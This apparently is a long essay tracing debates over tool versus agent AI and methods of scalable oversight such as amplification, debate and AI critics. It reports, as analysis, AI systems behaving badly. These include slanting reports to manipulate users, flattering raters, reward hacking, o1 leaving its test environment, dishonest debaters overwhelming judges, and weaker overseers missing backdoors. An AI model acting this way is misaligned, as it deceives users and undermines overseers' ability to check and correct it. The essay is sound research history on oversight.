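This argument has three premises. First, programmers must be able to separate the calculation from any action taken on its result. Second, the summary must come from a fixed procedure, so that the program does not choose its words to achieve a goal. Third, a tool must be useful enough for people to want one, which Karnofsky thought likely because nearly all the software he knew could run this way. If all three hold, people could inspect a machine's plans, test them on a small scale, and perhaps ask it how to build a safe agent.

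He contrasted this with the institute's plan to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI before anyone had built the machine. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most qualified people checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can learn from trying them out. He gave no calculation for this figure, which reflected his strong preference for experiments over proofs.

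Karnofsky foresaw several objections. Some people expected powerful AI to come from a program that rewrote itself, and thought such a program would inevitably be an agent. He replied that a self-improving process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others thought a tool would need to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He also considered that developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendly AI, so security measures that prevented them from launching an unsafe agent would be a better remedy.

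This last reply is less convincing now, because the companies competing to build agents also employ safety researchers. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams, years before agents became their main products. Competing developers may still use too little safety research, but they use some, and having it ready in advance makes it easier to use.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the institute had not answered the point about tools in clear writing.

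### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) answered within weeks in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but leaves out everything a programmer would have to specify. A planning tool needs a model of what the user wants, a model of the world, a method of finding good plans and a way to explain them. An agent needs most of the same parts, so the same specialists would have to work on both.

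Google Maps can score a route easily because a road network has definite distances, but general problems are harder. Mathematicians and programmers needed thirty years, and finally a cluster of computers, to show how to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. No unaided person can find such solutions. A tool that solved problems of this kind for the first time would have to do original research and write new programs, which would make its inner workings much harder to predict than a route planner's.

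Explaining a tool's recommendation is also difficult. A chess program may recommend a pawn move because of billions of positions it has examined, and a biological tool may propose a DNA sequence whose protein nobody can predict by hand. The user then has to trust the answer. If programmers try to fix this by rewarding the tool for what happens after the user reads its report, the report's wording becomes a way to bring about the rewarded outcomes.

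Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to the user. Half of users adopt it after an honest report, and 90 per cent do after a slanted one. A tool that rates its reports by their expected results scores the honest one 5 and the slanted one 9, so it shows the user the slanted one, even though all it can do is display reports on a screen. Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is unavoidable. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the prediction was accurate.

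Karnofsky had ruled this out by requiring a fixed reporting procedure, so the examples show what happens when programmers break his rule. Companies have since broken it by training chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users, a problem that arose without the model controlling any physical equipment.

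In a follow-up exchange, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a machine that would choose the best actions if it had unlimited computing power. Karnofsky suggested having AIXI compute a course of action, print it and answer questions about its effects, so that people could revise the goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining a vast number of programs. Nothing in those programs is labelled "people" or "cities", so people couldn't look up a plan's effect on either. AIXI's goal could also refer only to its own inputs, not to anything in the outside world.

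Today's language models avoid part of this difficulty because they have learned from human writing and can discuss a plan's effects in ordinary words. The readable summary Karnofsky described is therefore much easier to get than Yudkowsky's answer suggested. Checking whether the summary is true is harder, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Interpretability researchers are still working on this problem, which arises whether the model acts or only advises.

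Yudkowsky also argued that the institute had not been negligent, because tool AI was not an obvious solution. He wrote that McCarthy, Minsky, Good, Vinge and Isaac Asimov had not proposed it, and that it was not proposed in the leading AI textbook either. He added that most software acts without human approval. A computer moves data around its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program buys shares within microseconds. He was right that seeking approval is the exception, although Karnofsky could have answered that people had specified those narrow actions in advance.

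### Bostrom's oracles and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four types of AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands. A tool is software that nobody designed to pursue goals, whereas an oracle may well be an agent that is only allowed to answer questions.

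Oracles are attractive partly because people can confine them fairly easily, and because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 works. But most questions people would want to ask, such as how to run an economy, have no such check.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) summarised the problems Bostrom found with oracle and tool AIs. An oracle whose goal is to answer correctly might steer people towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even an honest oracle would give its owner enormous power. Bostrom worried that a tool's search, if powerful enough, may find a plan that meets the stated criteria in a way nobody intended. If the program also plans how to conduct its search, it may find that more computing power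 would help and try to get some. Something like an agent could then appear inside a program that nobody had built as one.

*Tools want to become agents* (2014) described a simpler route. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan within their means, the plan may well be to let the AI do the job, since the AI is the most capable resource they have. The owner still has to agree, so Karnofsky's safeguard is intact, but it only stops a machine from acting without permission and does nothing when people are glad to give it.

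Bostrom's worry about an inner agent is harder to assess from experience. Language models trained only to predict text could imitate an agent on request, which Gwern took as support for the worry. But such imitation is different from a search process that seizes computers to improve its answer. So far, it has mattered more that language models are easy to turn into working agents, because developers have deliberately done so.

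### Why Gwern expected tools to lose

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thought that even if Karnofsky's tools were safe, agents would replace them because agents would be cheaper and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a job has 90 minutes of work that AI can do and 10 minutes in which a person checks it, the job will still take at least 10 minutes however fast the AI becomes.

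| Speed of the AI's part | Total time | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 minutes | 10 per cent |
| 10 times faster | 19 minutes | 53 per cent |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 minutes | 92 per cent |

Removing the check from the original job would save a tenth of the time, but once the AI is 100 times faster, removing it makes the job 12 times as fast. The temptation to remove the check therefore grows as AI improves, even if checking is no less valuable than it was. Gwern added that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A traveller wants to arrive, and directions are a substitute for being taken there.

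His argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. Suppose a program must find the lowest harmful dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. If it can choose its tests, it can halve the range with each one and finish in 10. If it gets results for 100 doses picked at random, it will typically have about 20 doses left to search. On a larger scale, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

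Gwern also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only report. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent has learned when to refrain from acting. The proof is also only about performance, and a machine that can do more may perform better and still be more dangerous.

The argument about intelligence uses the word "action" too broadly. Gwern counted a network's decision to look harder at one part of a picture, or to spend longer on a hard question, as an action. Karnofsky had no objection to a program that does either, since neither affects anything outside the program. Choosing experiments does affect the world, but a person could approve each one. Much of the evidence therefore shows that active learning is useful but does little to show whether a machine needs freedom to act.

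The history of language models didn't fit either man's argument well. The models gained their broad abilities mostly by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything, so a system could become highly capable without being an agent. But the leading models of 2026 work as agents. Developers connected them to browsers, files and programming tools, and trained them on tasks that required action. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that companies do this because their users want it. Gwern was right that the market would choose agents, and the economic argument explains that choice better than the argument about intelligence does.

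Karnofsky was right that choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out. The same model can draft an email for someone to send or send it unasked, and many coding agents let users decide whether to approve each command. But this turns Karnofsky's default into an option that people can switch off when approval becomes tedious, so its safety depends on how often they keep choosing it.

The same website describes OpenAI's o1 model getting out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This fits Omohundro's argument that a machine pursuing a goal will take steps nobody asked for. It is weak evidence for his claim about self-preservation, because the model was trying to finish a task, not to survive.

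Even if agents were restricted, tool models could still make plans. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) argues that these plans could give dangerous agents a head start when they arrive. It even considers speeding up work on agents so that they appear before too many plans have accumulated. That seems unwise, since it accepts a known danger early to avoid an uncertain one later, but the post is right that a tool's output remains available to whoever builds an agent.

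### Drexler's many services

Drexler, whose earlier plan for confinement Vinge had rejected, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that safety researchers had borrowed the rational agent from an "idealized model of human decision makers". He thought this had led them to picture advanced AI as a single mind. He suggested that they look instead at how people develop AI and what they use it for.

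He called his alternative comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do any task people wanted. AI could improve very quickly without any program rewriting itself, because AI would automate the steps engineers already take to build it. Individual services could be agents, but each would have a limited job, limited resources and an end point.

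This weakens the premise about goals in Omohundro's argument. A service that must design a bridge by Friday within a fixed budget would waste that budget if it acquired computers for next year. Drexler also answered the problem of the slanted report by proposing that designers tell an adviser to score each plan by its results, assuming the client adopts it. Both wordings in the earlier example then score 10, so slanting the report gains nothing. Designers would have to want this remedy, and Drexler conceded that competition might still favour advisers whose messages please people more than they help them.

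Drexler's case also assumes that a set of specialised services can do nearly as well as a general agent. So far developers have found it cheaper to train one general model and give it different jobs. Because the same model can translate, write programs and plan research, it is easy to turn into a general agent. Drexler's idea of bounded tasks has held up better than his idea of separate components. A company can give a general model a definite assignment, a budget and access to only the files it needs, and use another model to check the result.

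Drexler also expected AI to speed up AI research without a machine that modifies itself. This describes current practice fairly well, since developers use existing models to help build new ones, but it does not settle whether people can supervise the process. He thought people could stay outside the fast inner steps, setting the aims and monitoring the results without approving every experiment. This is large-scale supervisory control, so Bainbridge's question about what the supervisor can follow applies fully.

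Drexler listed serious dangers in his own model, including services that help people build dangerous agents. He expected such agents to arrive, but in a world that already had very capable services, where they would be less valuable. People at the main laboratories heard this argument early. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler mentions giving much the same talk at OpenAI and DeepMind, so if they went on to build agents, it was not because they were unaware of the alternative.

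### Four other reasons to study agents

Yudkowsky's list of people who had not thought of tool AI is perhaps the best direct evidence that safety researchers inherited their subject from one side of computing. It contains founders of AI, AI researchers and science-fiction writers. Licklider and Shneiderman, by contrast, found it quite natural for the machine to propose and the person to decide. But Licklider saw this as a temporary arrangement, and neither man had offered it as a way to control a machine far more intelligent than its users.

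But Vinge examined intelligence amplification and Yudkowsky examined Engelbart's bootstrapping, and both gave reasons for preferring to think about AI. This rules out the simplest version of the historical claim, that safety researchers never encountered work on augmenting people. A weaker version may still be true, that they judged this work by standards the builders of autonomous AI had set, such as the speed of self-improvement.

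The split most plausibly reached safety research through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. It presents the field as the study of rational agents, and Russell later worked on the off-switch game. But the book defines "agent" broadly enough to include a medical program that asks questions and gives a diagnosis, so a student could learn the definition without picturing a machine that acts alone.

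In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring the most reward. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, defended it as a framework for describing AI because it separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. He was answering criticism from Yudkowsky, who he said made the same separation when discussing AI goals. The two disagreed about how to make AI safe, but both described it as something with motives. Reinforcement learning's successes with games in the 2010s probably strengthened the focus on agents, but they came too late to explain that focus in the work of Good, Vinge or Omohundro.

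Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, is a weaker explanation for the focus on agents. It made agents convenient to study, since a machine with a utility function is well defined. But Horvitz used the same mathematics without choosing to build an autonomous machine. He used it to decide when an office assistant should ask its user a question.

The remaining explanation is that researchers studied agents because they thought agents were the dangerous kind of AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began its account of the Singularity Institute's mission with Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traced the worry to Turing's 1951 remark that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Karnofsky agreed that agents were more dangerous, and he wanted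 tools for that reason. His main objection was to the institute's plan to build an agent as the solution. The belief that agents were dangerous explains why researchers studied them but not why the institute wanted to build one.

### What the problem list of 2016 includes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* helped bring the subject into mainstream machine learning. The paper, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes five problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. Readers can test whether each problem depends on the system being an agent by replacing the robot with a tool that only gives advice.

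| Problem | The cleaning robot | A tool that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Recommends a plan and leaves out the damage it would do |
| Reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the job) | Covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | Flatters people because they rate flattery highly |
| Scalable oversight | Must learn what to throw away from few human answers | Gives answers that its users cannot check |
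| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Has little to try unless people follow its suggestions |
| Distributional shift (conditions unlike those in training) | Takes habits from an office to a factory | Diagnoses patients unlike those in its data |

Four of the five problems also arise for a tool, so the choice of a robot affected the examples more than the research topics. The paper explained its focus on autonomous systems in terms of danger. It said that systems that only make recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm, while a system that directly controls something can do damage that people may be unable to correct. Alongside this explanation, it observed that reinforcement learning was becoming more promising.

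A more revealing omission from the list is the decline in attention and skill that human factors researchers had found in people overseeing machines. The focus on agents does not explain this omission, because pilots and plant operators also supervised machines that acted. Machine-learning researchers wrote the list and were looking for problems that machine learning could solve, so the separation between fields seems to have had its clearest effect here.

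### How the safety field grew, and how to tell the causes apart

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community that formed around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. It grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Astral Codex Ten gives a shorter history, in which university groups, company teams and wealthy donors followed a few "weird transhumanists" of the early 2000s. Both accounts suggest that many people joined because they feared a catastrophe. They would naturally have looked for the kind of AI most likely to cause one.

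Links with HCI came later and are harder to measure. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Hua Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers from HCI, language processing and machine learning. They argued that alignment research had concentrated on fitting AI to people rather than on helping people understand, judge and adapt to AI. The review shows that both kinds of work exist and that one framework can cover both. It does not count how often the fields cite each other, and even a low count would not explain why they rarely do.

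Better evidence would come from cases where these explanations predict different outcomes. If training in one tradition shaped the choice, researchers from HCI should choose tools more often than researchers from AI who are equally worried about catastrophe. If reinforcement learning was responsible, interest in agents should have risen after its successes. If beliefs about danger mattered most, researchers should have changed what they studied when the systems they considered dangerous changed.

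That last prediction has had one rough test. In the early 2020s the most capable public systems were chatbots that mainly answered questions, and many safety researchers turned to false answers, flattery and harmful advice. As companies released agents, attention moved back to what AI systems do when they act. Researchers' focus apparently changed with the systems available, which counts against the idea that they were working from a fixed picture inherited from the 1960s. The change fits the explanation based on danger, but it also fits a simpler one, that people study whatever they can get access to.

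Grant records could help distinguish between these possibilities. Karnofsky later helped lead a foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, that became one of the safety field's largest funders and granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. A historian could check how many applicants proposed to work on tools, how the foundation judged their proposals, and the reasons it gave for any rejections.

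## Amplification: using AI to help people judge AI

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 problem list, was already working on one of its five problems, scalable oversight. He wanted to give AI helpers to the person supervising an AI system, then use that person's improved judgement to train better helpers. His approach looks a lot like Engelbart's plan for augmenting people, and it became one of the main ideas in alignment research.

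### Iterated amplification and HCH

To train a model, developers need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably say which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, at least not without waiting ten years to see how one turns out. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up the missing judgement from easier ones:

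1. A person takes a question and writes sub-questions that would help to answer it. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the results into one answer.
2. The model learns to imitate the whole team. Given the original question, it practises producing in one go the answer that the person and the copies reached together.
3. The person now has better helpers, moves on to harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

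At first the model's answers are random, so the person effectively works alone and the model learns to answer only simple questions. Once it gets those right, the person can split slightly harder questions into simple ones. For the transit designs, the sub-questions might be about usefulness, cost and risk.

The person is needed because nothing else defines a good answer. Deciding whether a cheaper system is worth longer delays, for example, takes a value judgement, and the model is supposed to learn such judgements from how the person weighs the sub-answers. The teamwork can be inefficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one alone, the model still has something better than itself to imitate.

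Christiano also described an ideal version, in which the model imitates the person perfectly. The model then answers as the person would if they could consult the model, which itself answers as the person would with the model's help, and so on. He called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can run it, but it gives the training a target. In 2016 he considered it the best available precise definition of what a person would conclude after much better deliberation.

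*Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, makes the idea more concrete by asking readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 equally able assistants. The assistants also have 15 minutes each, but work so fast that their answers seem instant. If each assistant has 100 more, the team has 10,101 members and can do about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes. Splitting up thinking this way is called factored cognition, and the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can answer hard questions this way. It might fail for a question in advanced physics, where 15 minutes may not be enough to understand even a small part of the problem.

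The 2018 experiments were much more modest, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages. In one of five toy tasks, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after many shuffles. The question of where an item is after 32 shuffles can be split into two: where it is after 16, and where another 16 would move an item from that position. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions instead of tens of millions of correct answers.

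A short hand-written program split the questions, and no people took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people could do the same for real problems.

### A resemblance to Engelbart

Like the executive process in Engelbart's process hierarchies, the person who coordinates the copies chooses the next task and supervises the rest. The cycle also resembles bootstrapping, because each improved helper is used to make the next. These similarities alone don't show that alignment researchers got the idea from him.

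There is no documented link, though. Christiano and colleagues cite nothing by Engelbart. They compare their method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by learning to imitate the results of its own longer searches. They support their main assumption by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform any single member. Borrowing from Engelbart tends to be easy to spot. *The Design of Artifacts for Augmenting Intellect*, from the MIT Media Lab, for example, describes a project that explicitly extends his process hierarchies to devices for memory and decision-making. Christiano may have absorbed something indirectly, but he would hardly have needed a source, because splitting a problem into smaller problems of the same kind is routine in programming.

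In Engelbart's scheme, the person keeps the hierarchy as a way of working that lets them follow a large problem. In iterated amplification, training discards the hierarchy, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But a person who receives the final answer does not receive the steps, so they are no better able to check it and have to trust that every round of training went well.

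### When one wrong step spoils the answer

Suppose a question splits into ten sub-questions, and each of those into ten more. This makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 steps. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, and any wrong step spoils the final answer, the chance that the final answer is right is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33 per cent. With a third level of splitting there are 1,111 steps, and the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

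EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* found this kind of decay in GPT-3, an early language model, on nested arithmetic problems. When the problems were split into steps, the model solved 66 per cent of the simplest ones, 39 per cent of those nested one level deeper and 17 per cent of those nested two levels deeper, compared with 15, 4 and 2 per cent when it answered in one go.

The usual reply is error correction. If several copies answer each sub-question and vote, most random mistakes disappear. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. The system asked a language model for one move at a time and kept asking until one answer led every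 other by a fixed number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted answers, because their reasoning may well have been wrong too. The system finished without an error, and relatively small models were good enough.

If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability *pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*). For *p* = 0.99 and a lead of two, the right answer wins 9,801 times in 9,802.

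| Levels below the first question | Steps | Success without voting | With a lead of two | With a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.001% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 11,111 | practically 0 | 32% | 98.9% |

An answer usually gains a two-vote lead after only two votes, so requiring that lead roughly doubles the work. The extra work is well worth it here, but the puzzle suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance, each step had one right answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Answers are harder to match in a task like assessing a transit plan, where two sensible assessments may not share a sentence.

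Voting also does harm when the model is usually wrong. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a lead of two votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 31 per cent, and requiring a lead of four lowers it to 16 per cent. A single sub-question that misleads most copies can therefore spoil the answer almost every time, however well they vote on the other 110. Christiano recognised this problem in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines that he goes badly wrong on one day in a million, and thinks a group of his copies could probably reduce this to one day in a billion. But the group doesn't give this protection when a situation makes many copies go wrong at once.

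The 33 per cent figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong step doesn't always make the final answer wrong. A person who gets an absurd cost estimate can notice and ask again. Only an experiment with people can show how often they notice.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought ran some of these experiments. In one, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

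Some players spent their whole ten minutes reading what others had written. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug survived to the end because nobody had time to find it. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This supports the hypothesis a little, since a player can do such a job without understanding the whole problem. But the volunteers were inexperienced and many chains were short, so the low score is weak evidence of what a practised team could do.

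*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) then tested whether people could evaluate an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step, such as a sub-claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

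The trial collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method classified 69 per cent of claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies as low as 55 per cent. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

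The judges' mistakes are more informative than the score. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Each was reasonable, but the reviewer was excited about the film's art, and the judges failed to notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics. The rebuttal could not point this out because it had to consist of quotations, and no quotation can show that something is missing. Larger arguments might help in some cases, but somebody who sees one piece at a time is likely to miss a gap between the pieces.

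### Supervising the process, and Elicit

Ought next considered what a developer should reward. *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising outcomes, or training a system on how well its results turn out, with supervising process, or training it to take steps that people consider sound. Astronomers, for example, trusted the plan for unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood each part of it, without having seen many similar telescopes unfold.

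Ought preferred process because outcomes are often unavailable, since nobody can wait 30 years to grade a forecast, and because training on outcomes encourages reward hacking. But Ought admitted that training on outcomes tends to prevail. Once engineers have a working set of understandable parts, they can nearly always improve the overall score by tuning the parts together, and the parts can then no longer be understood individually.

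The idea spread more widely than Ought's experiments did. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it through Karnofsky to Ought and mainly to Christiano, and adds that it has also been called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") since January 2025. An AI system trained this way learns to take steps that an overseer approves of in advance, and gets no reward for how they later turn out.

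Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution, also did well in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that it beat feedback on the final answer, even when measured by final answers. In the underlying work, from 2023, a model that judged steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of test problems, compared with 72 per cent for one that judged final answers. Yet the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, after finding that step-by-step reward models were not worth the extra computation. Ought's forecast about outcomes looks right so far, at least where a computer can check the answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by agents often lacks the reliable labels for each step that make process supervision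 work in mathematics.

Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that searches for papers, extracts the relevant facts and summarises them. Ought described Elicit's design as an implementation of factored cognition. Elicit later became an independent company with $9 million in seed funding and reported more than 200,000 users a month at the time. It now advertises that over five million researchers trust it.

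Elicit has shifted from a tool towards an agent. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes a feature that looks for new evidence every day or week, updates a user's summary and reports what changed. Elicit keeps some of the original idea by attaching citations to each sentence, so a reader can check one claim at a time. Readers who do this are in the position of Ought's judges. They can confirm that every sentence has support and still miss a study that the summary left out.

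### Critics, debaters and the people who judge them

A simpler way to help a reviewer is to have a model point out possible flaws. William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's film-review trial, later tested this with colleagues at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Reviewers who read AI-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries than reviewers without them. The models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, which is worrying in a tool meant to help reviewers.

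*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes in a model's code, raters preferred the AI's critique to a human reviewer's 63 per cent of the time. The AI also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer false ones, so the person's contribution here was mainly to filter out false reports. This is useful because false alarms quickly wear people out, but it is a smaller job than judging the code.

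Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a person who may know little about the subject picks the winner. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Both have a tree of sub-questions, but the debaters follow only one path through it. If one disputes the other's cost estimate, and then a particular figure in that estimate, the judge has to look at only three of the 111 steps. A dishonest debater should lose because an honest opponent will dispute the weakest step.

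Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and, in 2020, found a serious problem with the method. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the faulty step, even though there must be one. The honest debater can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Whether debate works therefore depends on what people can follow, and machine-learning researchers had no special expertise in that. Irving and Amanda Askell argued this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). If developers learn what people value by asking them, the answers will reflect people's biases, ignorance and mistakes in reasoning. Some ways of asking will bring out better judgement than others, and finding them requires expertise in running experiments on people. Models could not yet debate in ordinary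 language, so Irving and Askell suggested having people play the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers could then discover a flaw in the method before anyone relied on it.

Such experiments have had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one short argument for each of two answers to a hard reading-comprehension question, and the arguments did not help them answer it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates between people who had read a story, judged by people who had not. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

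Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges who had not read the story chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, and 60 per cent of the time without any help. This is the best result for debate with human judges, but the judges lacked information more than ability. They could have read the story themselves, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and also tested tasks such as mathematics, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker reasoner. Debate improved on the judge's direct answers when the judge lacked a text, but the results were mixed when the judge lacked skill. The second case is closer to supervising a system more capable than its supervisor.

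### What happens as the gap grows

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, and scored both sides with Elo ratings, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means the weaker player can expect to win about one chess game in eleven. They also calculated the best number of steps in a chain of oversight where each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

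At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded in 52 per cent of debates, but in about 14 per cent of games of Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), 10 per cent of attempts to detect a backdoor in code and 9 per cent of attempts to control a simulated war-game adviser. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These are games between models, and the ratings measure ability only roughly, so the figures are not reliable forecasts. But they are evidence against the hope that a chain of helpers can make up for any difference in ability. Oversight succeeded much more often in debate than in backdoor detection, which suggests that a supervisor should have a second strong system argue back wherever possible.

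*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites this study as related work. Its own method limits how boldly an agent may act while in use, with statistical guarantees, instead of training a model that is easier to judge or arranging an argument.

These methods are less established in practice than their number suggests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies may be using them without publishing it, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build critics into its work with human raters. Even so, the record is thin after eight years of research into a method meant to keep up with AI.

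*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. AI helpers can increase the oversight people can provide, but a company may still skip it to save time or money. AI also produces more work that needs oversight. If an AI critic doubles a reviewer's speed but the amount of code grows tenfold, the gap widens.

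### Who does the judging

Engelbart's (1963) aims in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* included helping people comprehend things faster and better. Iterated amplification, by contrast, uses the person's judgement mainly to train a model. The model needs a good answer to imitate, and the training works the same whether or not the person who gave that answer learned anything.

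When a method depends on human judgement, it makes sense to look for ways to get that judgement with less human effort. The 2018 paper already included a second model that learned to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers, so that the person would have less to do. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that the amplification step does not always need a human. Kenton's judges and Engels's overseers were also models.

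Irving and Askell wanted people to stand in for models that did not exist yet, but researchers now often use models in place of human judges. They have good reasons to do so, since training can require millions of judgements and no laboratory can hire enough careful people to make them. Model judges also let researchers run thousands of debates in the time it would take to recruit a few dozen volunteers. But a debate that persuades a weak model might not persuade a person, or might persuade a person of something false, and a model judge may share the debaters' blind spots.

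*Comprehension Audits* reports finding no research on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Its proposed audits would check people's comprehension, which brings back part of Engelbart's aim. Debate researchers could add a small version of this to almost any study with human judges by asking the judge, after the verdict, a new question about the same material that only someone who understood it would get right. A judge who picks the correct winner but fails this question has still supplied a good training signal, but would be of little use as a supervisor without an honest debater to help.

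## Tools for the researchers who work on AI safety

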